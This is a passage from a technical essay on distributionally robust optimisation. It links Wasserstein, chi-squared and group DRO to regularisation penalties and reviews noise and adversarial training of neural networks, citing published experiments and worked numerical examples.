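Dividing the total loss by n turns the shared budget into a limit on the average distance that points move. Wasserstein DRO uses the same limit but also allows the adversary to split points. The training data become n piles of probability, each of mass 1/n, and a transport plan π specifies how much mass goes from each place to each other place. The type-p Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan that turns one distribution into the other:

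$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\,\|z-z'\|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

Higher orders p give more weight to long moves, and at p = ∞ the transport cost is the longest distance that any mass travels. A plan that moves one of 100 points by 20 units has a transport cost of 0.2 at p = 1, 2 at p = 2 and 20 at p = ∞, while a plan that moves every point by 0.2 has a transport cost of 0.2 at every p. Within the radius r, the adversary may use inputs that never occurred in training, whereas divergence balls only allow it to reweight the existing examples.

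### The penalty for logistic regression

Logistic regression replaces the hinge with the smooth loss ln(1 + e^(−m)). Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and co-authors linked it to Wasserstein DRO in 2015, and Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, prove a general theorem that covers both the logistic and the hinge loss. Suppose that the adversary can move inputs but not labels, which amounts to setting an infinite distance between examples with different labels. At p = 1,

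$$\sup_{W_1(Q,P_n)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ln(1+e^{-m})\big] \;=\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ln(1+e^{-m_i}) \;+\; r\|w\|_*,$$

where P_n is the distribution of the training data.

The increase can't exceed r‖w‖_*, because the loss never rises by more than the margin falls, and an average movement of r lowers the average margin by at most r‖w‖_*. For example, let w = (3, 4) and r = 0.2, which makes the limit 1.0, and suppose that every training example has a margin of 2 and a loss of 0.13. Moving every point by 0.2 lowers the margins to 1 and raises the average loss by only 0.19. Moving one hundredth of the mass by 20 units instead lowers the margin there to −98 and raises the loss there to 98, so the average loss rises by 0.98. Moving one thousandth of the mass by 200 units raises the average loss by 0.998. The adversary can get as close to the limit as desired but can't reach it.

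With the hinge loss, the same trick means the data no longer have to be non-separable, because probability mass moved far enough always gets past the flat part of the loss. However, the equality now depends on the adversary creating a few unrealistic outliers. If inputs have a limited range, as pixel brightness does, the adversary can't create them, and the penalty is in general only an upper bound.

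The equality also fails if labels can change. Flipping the label of an example with margin m raises its logistic loss by exactly m. If a flip uses as much of the budget as moving an input by 0.3, flipping raises the loss more than moving inputs does whenever the margin exceeds 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. The increase in loss then depends on the margins in the data as well as on the weights. Gao and colleagues note that the robust problem is still convex, so one can solve it directly instead of using the penalty.

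### Smooth losses and the gradient

For other smooth losses, the approximate link given earlier for separate budgets has a version for other orders p too. With F again the loss on one data point, Gao and colleagues prove under technical conditions that

$$\sup_{W_p(Q,P_n)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[F(w,z)] = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n F(w,z_i)+r\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla_z F(w,z_i)\|_*^{\,q}\Big)^{1/q}+o(r), \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

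The order p determines how the penalty combines the gradient's lengths across the examples. It uses the mean at p = ∞, the root mean square at p = 2, and the largest value at p = 1. For logistic regression with w = (3, 4) and two examples with margins of 2 and −2, the gradients have lengths 0.60 and 4.40, so the penalties are 2.5r, 3.14r and 4.40r.

At p = 1, the exact penalty is 5r, and the largest gradient approaches it only as more data arrive. When p is at least 2 and the gradient changes at a bounded rate, the approximation error is at most proportional to r². At p = ∞ and r = 0.2, the penalty in the example gives an increase of 0.50, compared with 0.55 in the true worst case. The formula doesn't require a linear model, and researchers had already used, as a heuristic, similar input-gradient penalties in neural networks.

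### Choosing the radius

Because of these links, the penalty strength is measured as a distance in the input space, so it can again be chosen from knowledge of the noise. As with the lasso, Xu and colleagues suggest setting the support vector machine's budget so that the total size of the noise has only a small probability, such as 5 per cent, of exceeding it. The penalised loss then bounds the loss on the noise-free inputs with 95 per cent probability. Given a prior distribution over the total disturbance, setting the budget to the expected total minimises the average worst-case loss. They also propose splitting the training set in two and treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other, which indicates the size and typical direction of the shifts. Ginodi (2010), in *Gaussian Robust Classification*, builds the noise into the loss by letting an adversary surround each point with Gaussian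 noise of limited total variance, and uses that variance as the tuning parameter. In his experiments, the resulting classifiers did as well as support vector machines and occasionally slightly better.

A different approach chooses the radius to guarantee performance on new data from the same source. If the ball around the training data contains the true distribution, the worst-case loss over the ball is at least as high as the expected loss on new examples. Wu, Li and Mao (2022) explain in *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the standard way to ensure the ball contains the true distribution needs a radius of order N^(−1/max(2,k)), where N is the number of examples and k the number of dimensions. With 20 dimensions, halving this radius takes about a million times as much data.

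Blanchet, Kang and Murthy avoided this problem by choosing the radius to build a confidence region for the best weights, which doesn't require the ball to contain the true distribution. The radius then shrinks like 1/√N, so halving it takes only four times as much data. Wu and colleagues point out that this guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples. For models that predict with a weighted sum of the inputs, they prove bounds with the same rate for any finite sample and every order p.

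The finite-sample bounds give the right rate for the radius, but their constants can be too large to use. Zhang, Mao and Wang (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression*, prove such a bound for predicting quantiles. With 30 features and 10,000 examples, their formula gives a radius of more than 20, even for the median. In their simulations with 30 features, they searched radii only up to 2 and recorded the smallest one for which the guarantee held in at least 95 per cent of 100 trials. This radius fell roughly as 1/√N, as did the radius that cross-validation selected and the one with the lowest test loss. Practitioners can therefore use the theory to adjust a radius as the dataset grows, but they still have to find a good starting value.

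A shrinking radius guards against overfitting but, as with the square-root lasso, doesn't reflect the size of real disturbances. *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Shen, 2026) therefore keeps the radius fixed for adversarial training. It proves that, with high probability, the best achievable worst-case loss on the training data is close to the best achievable under the true distribution. This guarantee concerns performance under attack, whereas the bounds with shrinking radii concern performance on unaltered data.

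### Higher-order balls and quantile regression

The exact penalty for the hinge and logistic losses requires p = 1, where moving a little mass very far uses little of the adversary's budget. At p = 2, suppose r = 0.1 and w = (3, 4). If every margin is 0, the adversary can raise the average hinge loss by 0.5. If every margin is 2, the best attack moves a sixteenth of the mass by 0.4 and raises the average loss by only 0.0625. The weights are the same in both cases, so a penalty that depends only on the weights cannot equal both increases.

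Some losses keep an exact formula if they grow as fast as the cost of transport. Chu, Lin and Toh (2024), in *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations*, give conditions under which the worst case for a loss that is the pth power of another function is

$$\Big[\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n F(w,z_i)\Big)^{1/p}+r\,L(w)\Big]^p,$$

where L(w) is the steepest rate at which that other function can rise. Squared error at p = 2 gives the formula behind the square-root lasso, and the squared hinge loss also qualifies. Here the penalty is added to the pth root of the average loss, not to the average loss itself.

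Zhang and colleagues ask which losses keep a simple additive penalty when p is greater than 1. They study quantile regression, which predicts a chosen quantile of the target, such as the level that demand will stay below 90 per cent of the time. Its check loss charges α for each unit by which the prediction is too low and 1 − α for each unit by which it is too high. At α = 0.9, predicting too low is nine times as costly. For every p, the lowest achievable worst-case loss equals

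$$\min_{w,s}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_\alpha(t_i-w\cdot x_i-s)\;+\;c_{\alpha,p}\,r\,\|(w,-1)\|_*,$$

where ℓ_α is the check loss and s the intercept. The −1 appears because the adversary can also move the targets. At α = 0.9 the coefficient c is 0.9 for p = 1, 0.3 for p = 2 and 0.18 for p = ∞.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that, for p above 1, no other convex loss has this property except shifted and rescaled versions of the check loss. Their result covers models with a free intercept. It requires that, for every data distribution, the worst-case loss at the best intercept exceeds the nominal loss by a fixed multiple of the radius.

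The intercept is also the reason that two models can have equal training objectives and still make different predictions. At p = ∞, let ρ = r‖(w, −1)‖_* be the most that the adversary can change the error u of a prediction. The worst check loss is then

$$\ell_\alpha\big(u+(2\alpha-1)\rho\big)+2\alpha(1-\alpha)\rho.$$

Except at the median, the adversary in effect shifts all the errors in the direction that the loss penalises more, and adds a constant. The robust model cancels the shift by moving its intercept by (2α − 1)ρ, leaving only the constant, which is the penalty. A model trained with the penalty doesn't make this correction, so the two models have the same slopes w and the same optimal objective value, but different intercepts. At p = 2, with α = 0.9, w = (3, 4) and r = 0.1, the robust model predicts 0.68 higher for every input. At p = 1, the penalised solution solves the robust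 problem without correction.

The higher intercept can help even when the data hasn't shifted. With little data, quantile regression tends to underestimate high quantiles, and shrinking the slopes doesn't fully fix this. In simulations with 30 features, 50 examples and α = 0.9, the correct intercept was 6.41. Ordinary quantile regression estimated 3.20, the penalised version 4.44 and the robust version (p = 2) 7.21. The robust model had a lower test loss than the penalised one at 50 and 100 examples. With 200 examples, the gap was narrower and the robust intercept was further from the correct value than the penalised one (7.73 against 6.12), but overshooting adds little to the loss at this quantile. These tests drew new data from the training distribution, so they measure ordinary generalisation and not protection against shifted data. They also left out an obvious comparison with a penalised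 model whose intercept is tuned separately.

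## Reweighted training data, variance penalties and rare groups

Some adversaries can change only how much each training example counts, not its input or label. The matching penalty applies to differences in loss between examples, so it pushes training towards the examples the model handles badly, which often belong to rare categories. But when a large neural network fits every training example, this adversary can barely raise the loss unless training also includes an ordinary regulariser.

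### A penalty on the spread of the losses

Ordinary training gives each of the n examples a share of 1/n in the average loss. Let the adversary choose other shares p_i, which must be non-negative and sum to one, and let h_i = np_i − 1 be the relative change in the share of example i. A chi-squared ball of radius c contains all the shares for which the mean square of these changes is at most c². Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, derive the worst case in a few lines. If ℓ_i is the loss on example i, and the losses have mean ℓ̄ and standard deviation s, then

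$$\sum_i p_i\ell_i \;=\; \bar\ell+\frac1n\sum_i h_i(\ell_i-\bar\ell) \;\le\; \bar\ell+c\,s.$$

The equality holds because the changes h_i sum to zero, and the inequality follows from Cauchy–Schwarz. The adversary reaches the limit by setting h_i = c(ℓ_i − ℓ̄)/s, which changes each share in proportion to how far the example's loss is from the mean.

Suppose c = 0.2 and four examples have losses of 0, 0, 0 and 4. The mean loss is 1 and the standard deviation is √3 ≈ 1.73. The adversary lowers each of the first three shares from 0.25 to about 0.221 and raises the last to about 0.337. The average loss rises from 1 to about 1.346, which equals 1 + 0.2 × 1.73.

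The penalty equals the increase in the average loss as long as this recipe leaves every share non-negative. In the example above, that holds up to c = √3, where the last data point has all the weight and the average loss is 4. A larger radius cannot raise the average loss further, but the formula keeps rising, so the penalty is then only an upper bound on the increase. Duchi and Namkoong prove that it overstates the increase by at most c² times the range of the losses. They set c = √(2ρ/n) for a constant ρ, so the radius shrinks as the dataset grows. The penalty is then √(2ρ) times s/√n, the standard error of the average loss, so the robust objective is roughly the upper end of a confidence interval for the loss on new data.

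Penalising the standard deviation directly generally gives a non-convex objective, even when the loss is convex. The worst case over shares is convex whenever the loss is, for the same reason that a support function is. The two objectives also treat unusually good results differently. At c = 1, the direct penalty gives losses of 0, 4, 4 and 4 a value of 3 + 1.73 = 4.73, and losses of 4, 4, 4 and 4 a value of 4. It therefore favours a model that does worse on the first example and no better on the rest. The worst case over shares is 4 for both models. *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016) makes the same point about investment, where a variance penalty counts unexpectedly high returns against a portfolio, while the robust objective penalises only the downside.

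Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, let the adversary choose any shares but penalise it for departing from equal shares. If the penalty is the mean square of the h_i divided by 2δ, the adversary's best choice is h_i = δ(ℓ_i − ℓ̄), and the worst case is the mean plus δ/2 times the variance (again provided no share becomes negative). For other divergences this result is approximate. They find that a little robustness reduces the variance far more than it worsens the mean, because the mean is flat around its optimum. Suppose, near the ordinary solution w = 0, the mean loss is 1 + w² and the variance is 3 − 2w. With δ = 0.1 the robust solution is w = 0.05, which raises the mean by 0.0025 and lowers the variance by 0.1.

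### Hard examples without group labels

A penalty on the size of the coefficients pulls them towards zero, and its effect depends on the units of the inputs. The chi-squared adversary depends only on the losses, so, as Duchi and Namkoong note, measuring a feature in centimetres instead of metres does not change the predictions of a linear model. For the same reason, the robust objective gives no protection against fragility that does not affect the training losses, such as reliance on thermometers that drift. The two thermometer models from the first section have the same loss under every reweighting.

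The robust objective can improve performance on examples with high losses. Duchi and Namkoong tested this on 6,590 amino-acid sequences, of which the HIV-1 protease enzyme cuts 1,360. They trained logistic regression with a cap on the sum of absolute weights, and averaged the results over 50 random splits of the data. Ordinary training misclassified 18.8 per cent of the rarer class on test data and 3.2 per cent of the common one. At ρ = 10,000, the robust objective lowered the error on the rarer class to 14.7 per cent and left the error on the common class almost unchanged at 3.3 per cent. This radius corresponds to c ≈ 1.8, much larger than the radii that motivate the variance formula, so the result is evidence for the robust objective more than for a standard-deviation penalty. The average logistic loss on test data rose from 0.17 to 0.30 while the classification errors fell, which Duchi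 and Namkoong say they can't explain.

The task in a second experiment was to classify Reuters news articles by topic. Economics was the rarest of four topics, with about 15 per cent of the articles. At ρ = 100,000, the share of economics articles that the classifier found rose from 67.6 to 76.8 per cent, while the share of its economics labels that were correct fell from 89.0 to 86.6 per cent. At ten times that ρ, the share of correct economics labels dropped to 74.8 per cent.

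The adversary in these experiments increases the weight of any example with a high loss. It has no information about which examples are rare, so it can also increase the weight of mislabelled ones.

### Worst case over known groups

If the designers know which groups are at risk, they can limit the adversary to changing the mix of groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied this method, group DRO. The adversary picks shares q_g for the groups, and the worst choice puts everything on the group with the highest average loss L_g:

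$$\max_{q}\sum_g q_g L_g(w)=\max_g L_g(w).$$

The algorithm keeps a share for each group, raises the shares of groups with high losses after each batch, and scales the training steps accordingly. It needs a group label for every training example but none at test time.

Sagawa and colleagues chose three tasks, each with a misleading cue. In Waterbirds, an artificial dataset, waterbirds usually appear against water and landbirds against land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training photographs show waterbirds on land. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity has blond hair, and 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are far more common in contradictions. Its smallest group has 1,521 of the 206,175 examples. They used two standard pre-trained networks,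 ResNet50 for images and BERT for text.

The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent, with ordinary training first and group DRO second.

| Regularisation | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0 / 76.9 | 41.1 / 41.1 | 65.7 / 66.4 |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3 / 84.6 | 37.8 / 86.7 | no gain |
| Early stopping | 6.7 / 86.0 | 25.0 / 88.3 | 66.0 / 77.7 |

With standard settings, both methods classified at least 99 per cent of the worst group's training examples correctly. When the loss is almost zero on every example, it is almost zero for the worst group too, so the robust objective has little left to improve. The models fitted the rare groups' training examples without learning a rule that generalised, so they failed on new members of those groups. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO made no difference with these settings, although it gained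 17 points on Waterbirds in their own results.

Raising the L2 penalty (the sum of squared weights) to 10,000 times its default strength on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA stopped the networks from fitting every training example, so the choice of objective mattered. Ordinary training fitted the rare group poorly, since getting all 56 waterbirds on land wrong lowers average training accuracy by only 1.2 points. Group DRO minimises the worst group's loss, so it couldn't sacrifice that group for a better average. The penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so group DRO's good training results on the rare group carried over to the test. Stopping after a few passes through the data had a similar effect. Robustness here therefore depended on regularisation, but the L2 penalty doesn't replace the adversary as norm penalties do in linear models, and without group DRO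 it made the worst group's results worse.

Even with strong penalties, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points in the smallest Waterbirds group, compared with 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to the loss of each group, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss of a group of 56 examples and 0.03 to that of a group of 3,500, so training gives more weight to the smaller group. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 96.6 to 93.7.

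Sampling every group equally often, without an adversary, gave much of the benefit of group DRO on Waterbirds and CelebA. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned all the methods on the same grid of settings, equal sampling reached worst-group accuracies of 88.0 per cent on Waterbirds and 83.3 on CelebA, against 91.4 and 88.9 for group DRO. On MultiNLI, however, equal sampling scored 64.8, below ordinary training at 66.4 and well below group DRO at 77.7. Average accuracy was between 1.4 and 3.5 points lower with group DRO than with ordinary training.

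### Later evidence on regularisation and rare groups

Recent work mostly supports the explanation that reweighting loses its effect once a model fits every training example. *Contextures* (2025) analyses group DRO as reweighting with weights that change during training, in the case where the training loss goes to zero. Linear regression with more features than examples shows why the effect disappears. Each gradient step adds a weighted sum of the training inputs to the coefficients, so training that starts from zero can only reach linear combinations of those inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits every example, and it is the interpolating solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. Changing the weights therefore changes the path training takes, but it still ends at this solution as long as every example keeps a positive weight.

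If training stops early, reweighting can affect which classes a network has learned. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Under the ordinary loss, the network could tell the common classes apart by step 40 but the rare ones only at step 183. With reweighting, it had made similar progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, the delay for rare classes grows with the square root of the imbalance, and suitable weights remove the delay. They used fixed weights and treated whole classes as groups, so their results explain why early stopping can help group DRO but don't test group DRO itself.

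*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces networks' high training accuracy and poor test accuracy on minority groups to a small portion of neurons that memorise the minority examples. *FairDropout* (2025) also finds signs of memorisation on CelebA and proposes a form of dropout, a regulariser that switches off neurons during training, to counter it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) applies group DRO to classifiers after ordinary training. The classifiers' losses were often so low that the weights hardly moved, but group DRO still usually did better than retraining only the last layer.

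The strong L2 penalty has a more mixed record. In *Rank2Replace* (2026), increasing weight decay (which shrinks the weights at every training step) from 0 to 0.1 raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 53.4 to 58.2 per cent at a learning rate of 0.0001, but lowered it from 58.3 to 49.3 per cent at a learning rate of 0.001. In *STaR-DRO* (2026), Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues fine-tuned Llama language models to label messages between patients and clinicians. Standard group DRO reduced the three smaller models' accuracy, by an average of 1.9 points on the main labels. With a modified method that increases only the shares of persistently hard groups, stronger regularisation lowered the validation loss in all nine groups and narrowed its range across groups from about 0.22–0.34 to 0.21–0.29.

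Regularisation can also help rare groups without a robust objective, depending on what it penalises. *Elastic Representation* (2025) reports that ordinary training with weight decay reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.9 per cent on Waterbirds but only 44.8 per cent on CelebA. Penalising the norm of the network's internal representation gave significantly higher worst-group accuracy and reduced average accuracy only slightly. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) tested methods that learn from masks marking the misleading parts of an input. For four of them, worst-group accuracy depended on weight decay and hardly at all on how many examples had masks. For another, weight decay made no difference. The evidence therefore supports Sagawa and colleagues' broader point, that fitting the training data perfectly hides differences between objectives, more strongly than it supports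 any particular penalty or regularisation strength.

Reweighting a group also requires training examples from that group. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports that group DRO raised ResNet50's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9 to 82.2 per cent when the training data included the minority groups. Without them, group DRO reached only 27.6 per cent, compared with 33.4 for ordinary training. Reweighting individual examples may still help in that setting. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) tested CVaR DRO, which needs no group labels and minimises the average loss over the worst fraction of examples. It raised worst-group accuracy from 46.4 to 58.0 per cent on a version of Waterbirds where the background always matches the bird, and from 64.9 to 73.1 on the usual version,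 though the second result varied by about 7 points between runs. Small differences on Waterbirds mean little in any case. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) excludes the dataset because some of its attributes are mislabelled, its smallest group is tiny and existing methods' scores have levelled off.

Group DRO also assumes that the distribution within each group is the same at test time as in training, since its adversary can change only the mix of groups. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of bird species within a minority group of Waterbirds, and most of the existing methods it tested lost notable worst-group accuracy. Its own method, which also lets the adversary change the distribution within each group, was more robust to this change.

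## Neural networks trained on noisy and adversarial inputs

Slightly changing a deep network's inputs during training has much the same effect as penalising its slope, the rate at which its output or loss changes with the input. The match is only approximate because the network is nonlinear, so its slope varies from one input to the next. Researchers have reported several other benefits of such training, especially features that work well on new tasks. However, it often lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs, and regularisation in general may explain some of the benefits better than robustness does.

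### Random noise

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what happens to the squared error when random noise ξ shifts each training input. Let f(x) be the network's output, and let the noise have mean zero and variance σ², independently for every input coordinate. For small noise,

$$f(x+\xi)\approx f(x)+\xi\cdot\nabla f(x)+\tfrac12\,\xi^{\top}H\xi,$$

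where ∇f is the gradient of the output and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. Now square the error and average over the noise. Terms with a single factor of ξ average to zero, and the product of two noise coordinates averages to σ² if they are the same coordinate and to zero otherwise. Up to terms of order σ⁴, this leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big(f(x+\xi)-t\big)^2\approx\big(f(x)-t\big)^2+\sigma^2\|\nabla f(x)\|^2+\sigma^2\big(f(x)-t\big)\,\mathrm{tr}\,H,$$

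where tr H is the sum of the second derivatives along each coordinate, a measure of curvature. (Bishop's paper prints half this coefficient for the last term, apparently by a slip that doesn't affect his conclusion.)

For a linear model, the curvature is zero, so the formula is exact at any noise level. With weights (3, 4) and σ = 0.1, noise adds 0.01 × 25 = 0.25 to the average loss. This added term is the ridge penalty, so ridge regression also minimises the average squared error under random input noise.

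In a deep network, noise acts as a penalty on the squared slope only if the last term is negligible. It is negligible if the network fits every training example almost exactly, because f(x) − t is then close to zero. Bishop shows that a weaker condition is enough. With plenty of data and a flexible network, the best output for an input is within order σ² of the average target for that input. Individual targets may lie far from the output, but the differences nearly cancel, so the whole term shrinks to order σ⁴. The term also vanishes wherever the output is locally linear. Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output the larger of zero and a weighted sum, are locally linear almost everywhere, though noise can still push an input across a kink between two linear pieces.

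The full formula is unsuitable as a training objective because its last term has no lower bound. For example, suppose a quadratic output lies 1 below the target, with zero slope and a curvature of 200. At σ = 0.1, the formula gives an average squared error of −1, which is impossible. The true average under Gaussian noise is 2.

*Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011) extends Bishop's result to other smooth losses, where noise adds a multiple of the summed second derivatives of the loss. For a two-class network with the logistic loss, Bishop's result amounts to a penalty on the squared slope of the score, multiplied by y(1 − y), where y is the predicted probability. This factor is 0.25 when y is 0.5 and about 0.01 when y is 0.01 or 0.99, so the noise mainly flattens the score near the boundary between the classes.

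### Noise that follows the data

Realistic images make up a tiny part of all possible combinations of pixel values. Researchers often assume they lie near a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. If so, ordinary noise points almost entirely away from the surface and produces inputs that would never occur. Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Staying on the Manifold*, instead project the noise onto the directions that run along the surface, or move the input along the surface itself. They show that projected noise penalises the slope only in those directions. In tests on synthetic three-dimensional surfaces, such as a rolled-up sheet and deformed spheres, these methods improved generalisation when the surface was highly curved and did at least as well as training without noise when it was simpler.

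Such noise protects less than ordinary noise, as the two thermometers from the first section illustrate. Their readings are equal throughout the data, so the data lie on a line. Ordinary noise with σ = 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.25 for the weights (3, 4) and 43.5 for the fragile weights (50, −43). Noise along the line adds 0.245 for both, because it changes both readings equally. A network can therefore be smooth across realistic inputs but still fragile to unrealistic ones.

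### Worst-case changes

An adversary chooses the input change that most increases the loss, so a maximum replaces the average over the noise. The first section showed that, to first order, the worst change within a radius r raises the loss by r times the dual norm of the loss gradient. If the adversary may change every pixel by up to r, the penalty is r times the sum of the absolute derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. The corresponding attack adds r to each pixel with a positive derivative and subtracts r from each pixel with a negative one. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy popularised this one-step attack in 2015.

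A network can be insensitive to random noise and still have no useful protection against an attack, because an adversary can do far more damage than random noise of the same size. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates. Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1 and that every derivative of the loss has an absolute value of 0.001. An adversary who changes each coordinate by 4/255, which is hard to see, can then raise the loss by about 2.4. Random noise with a standard deviation of 4/255 typically moves the loss by only 0.006, because most of the changes cancel. The ratio between these effects is the square root of the number of coordinates, here 388.

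### Why attacks take several steps

The first-order formula assumes that the slope stays the same throughout the allowed range. Suppose changing one input by d raises the loss by 2d − 25d², and the radius is 0.1. The slope at the start is 2, so the formula predicts a worst-case rise of 0.2. The one-step attack moves the full distance, overshoots the peak and lowers the loss by 0.05. Two steps of 0.02, with the slope recalculated in between, reach the true maximum, a rise of 0.04. The one-step attack therefore makes this model look safer than it is. Training against such an attack can also curve the loss surface so that the attack misses, without removing the weakness.

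Madry and co-authors trained against projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes an input in several small steps to increase the loss and returns it to the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) justify this approach in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* using Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient of a worst-case loss with respect to the weights equals the ordinary gradient at the worst input. Training can thus find a damaging input and update the weights as if it were an ordinary example. They used three attack steps, each needing an extra forward and backward pass through the network, so training required about four times the usual computation.

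The theorem assumes a convex problem and the true worst input, but neither assumption holds for deep networks. PGD may miss the worst attack, so accuracy under PGD can overstate a network's robustness.

One form of adversarial training penalises the largest change in the network's output. For a ReLU network, this objective exactly equals a penalty on the output's rate of change if all the allowed inputs lie within one linear piece of the network. *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses this result, which comes from Roth and co-authors. The equality is guaranteed only up to the distance from the input to the nearest boundary between linear pieces, which may be tiny, but Roth and co-authors found that the two objectives stay close over much larger distances.

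### More readable gradients

*Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks by Regularizing their Input Gradients* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2017) reports an early benefit for interpretability from penalising the squared length of the input gradient of the loss. On small images of digits and letters, the gradients of the penalised networks traced the shapes a person would use, while those of ordinary networks looked more like noise. People also rated the mistakes that attacks caused in the penalised networks as more reasonable.

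Adversarial training has a similar effect on larger images. Salman and colleagues reproduce a finding by Engstrom and colleagues that one can approximately reconstruct an image from a robust network's internal features. The same procedure fails to recover a recognisable picture from a standard network. These properties make robust networks easier to inspect, but a gradient that looks sensible to a person may not fully explain how the network decides.

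### The cost in clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Salman and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and varied the Euclidean radius within which the adversary could alter each image. The table gives the networks' accuracy on unaltered images, in per cent.

| Radius | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, four times as wide |
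|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.8 | 75.8 | 77.9 |
| 0.25 | 67.4 | 74.1 | 77.1 |
| 1 | 62.3 | 70.4 | 75.5 |
| 3 | 53.1 | 62.8 | 69.7 |
| 5 | 45.6 | 56.1 | 65.2 |

At a radius of 3 the smallest network loses 16.7 points and the widest 8.2. Radii below 0.1 cost almost nothing.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, prove that some tasks force a choice between accuracy and robustness, however much data there is. Suppose that one feature equals the label, +1 or −1, 95 per cent of the time, and that 900 weaker features each have a mean of 0.1 times the label and a variance of 1. Averaging the 900 weak features gives the right label 99.87 per cent of the time. But an adversary who can move every feature by 0.2 can shift each mean to −0.1 times the label, which reduces accuracy to 0.13 per cent. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95 per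 cent accurate with or without the attack. In this example, their theorem implies that any classifier that is 99 per cent accurate without the attack is at most 19 per cent accurate under it.

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) found a different cause in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*. They constructed a problem in which, with unlimited data, the best predictor is both accurate and robust. Adversarial training still increased the ordinary test error when data were limited. Their problem is convex, so poor optimisation can't be responsible. Adding unlabelled data, with labels supplied by a standard model, removed most of the trade-off. If this explanation applies to real images, the loss of accuracy comes partly from a shortage of data, whereas under the first explanation no amount of data would remove it.

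Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, studied the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They identified training images that an attack could push into the wrong category using less than a tenth of the allowed radius. Shrinking the changes to these images during training hardly affected the network's robustness, and a suitable radius improved clean accuracy. Shrinking the changes to the remaining images made the network much less robust. Part of the loss of accuracy may therefore come from attacking examples that are too close to the boundary for the network to learn anything useful from the attack. Their method, which uses a smaller radius for these images and adds a consistency penalty, improved the trade-off on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. All three datasets contain only small images, and the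 results don't prove that the trade-off can be eliminated.

Training on adversarial examples can even raise accuracy on clean images if the network handles the two separately. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method for this called AdvProp. Batch normalisation layers rescale a network's internal signals using their mean and variance, which differ between clean and attacked images. AdvProp therefore adds a second set of these layers for attacked images. Both kinds of image share all the other weights, and at test time the network uses only the normalisation layers for clean images.

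AdvProp raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier of the time, by 0.7 points. It improved results by 6.5 points on artificially corrupted images and by 7.0 points on natural photographs selected to fool classifiers. Larger networks gained more. Adversarial examples can therefore regularise a network without the usual loss of accuracy. This doesn't refute the trade-off between accuracy and resistance to attack, because AdvProp aimed to improve recognition of ordinary and corrupted images, not to protect the deployed network from deliberate attacks.

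### Transfer to new image tasks

Salman and colleagues asked whether robust networks make better starting points for other tasks, even though they are worse at ImageNet. They took networks trained on ImageNet, with and without an adversary, and adapted them to 12 classification tasks by training either only a new final layer (fixed-feature transfer) or all the weights (full-network transfer). They used ordinary training for the adaptation and tested on clean images. For each task they chose the best architecture and training settings, and for robust networks also the best radius, then averaged ten fresh runs. The table gives percentage accuracy on some of the tasks, with the standard network first and the robust one second.

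| Task | Fixed features | Full network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 60.1 / 81.2 | 86.2 / 89.2 |
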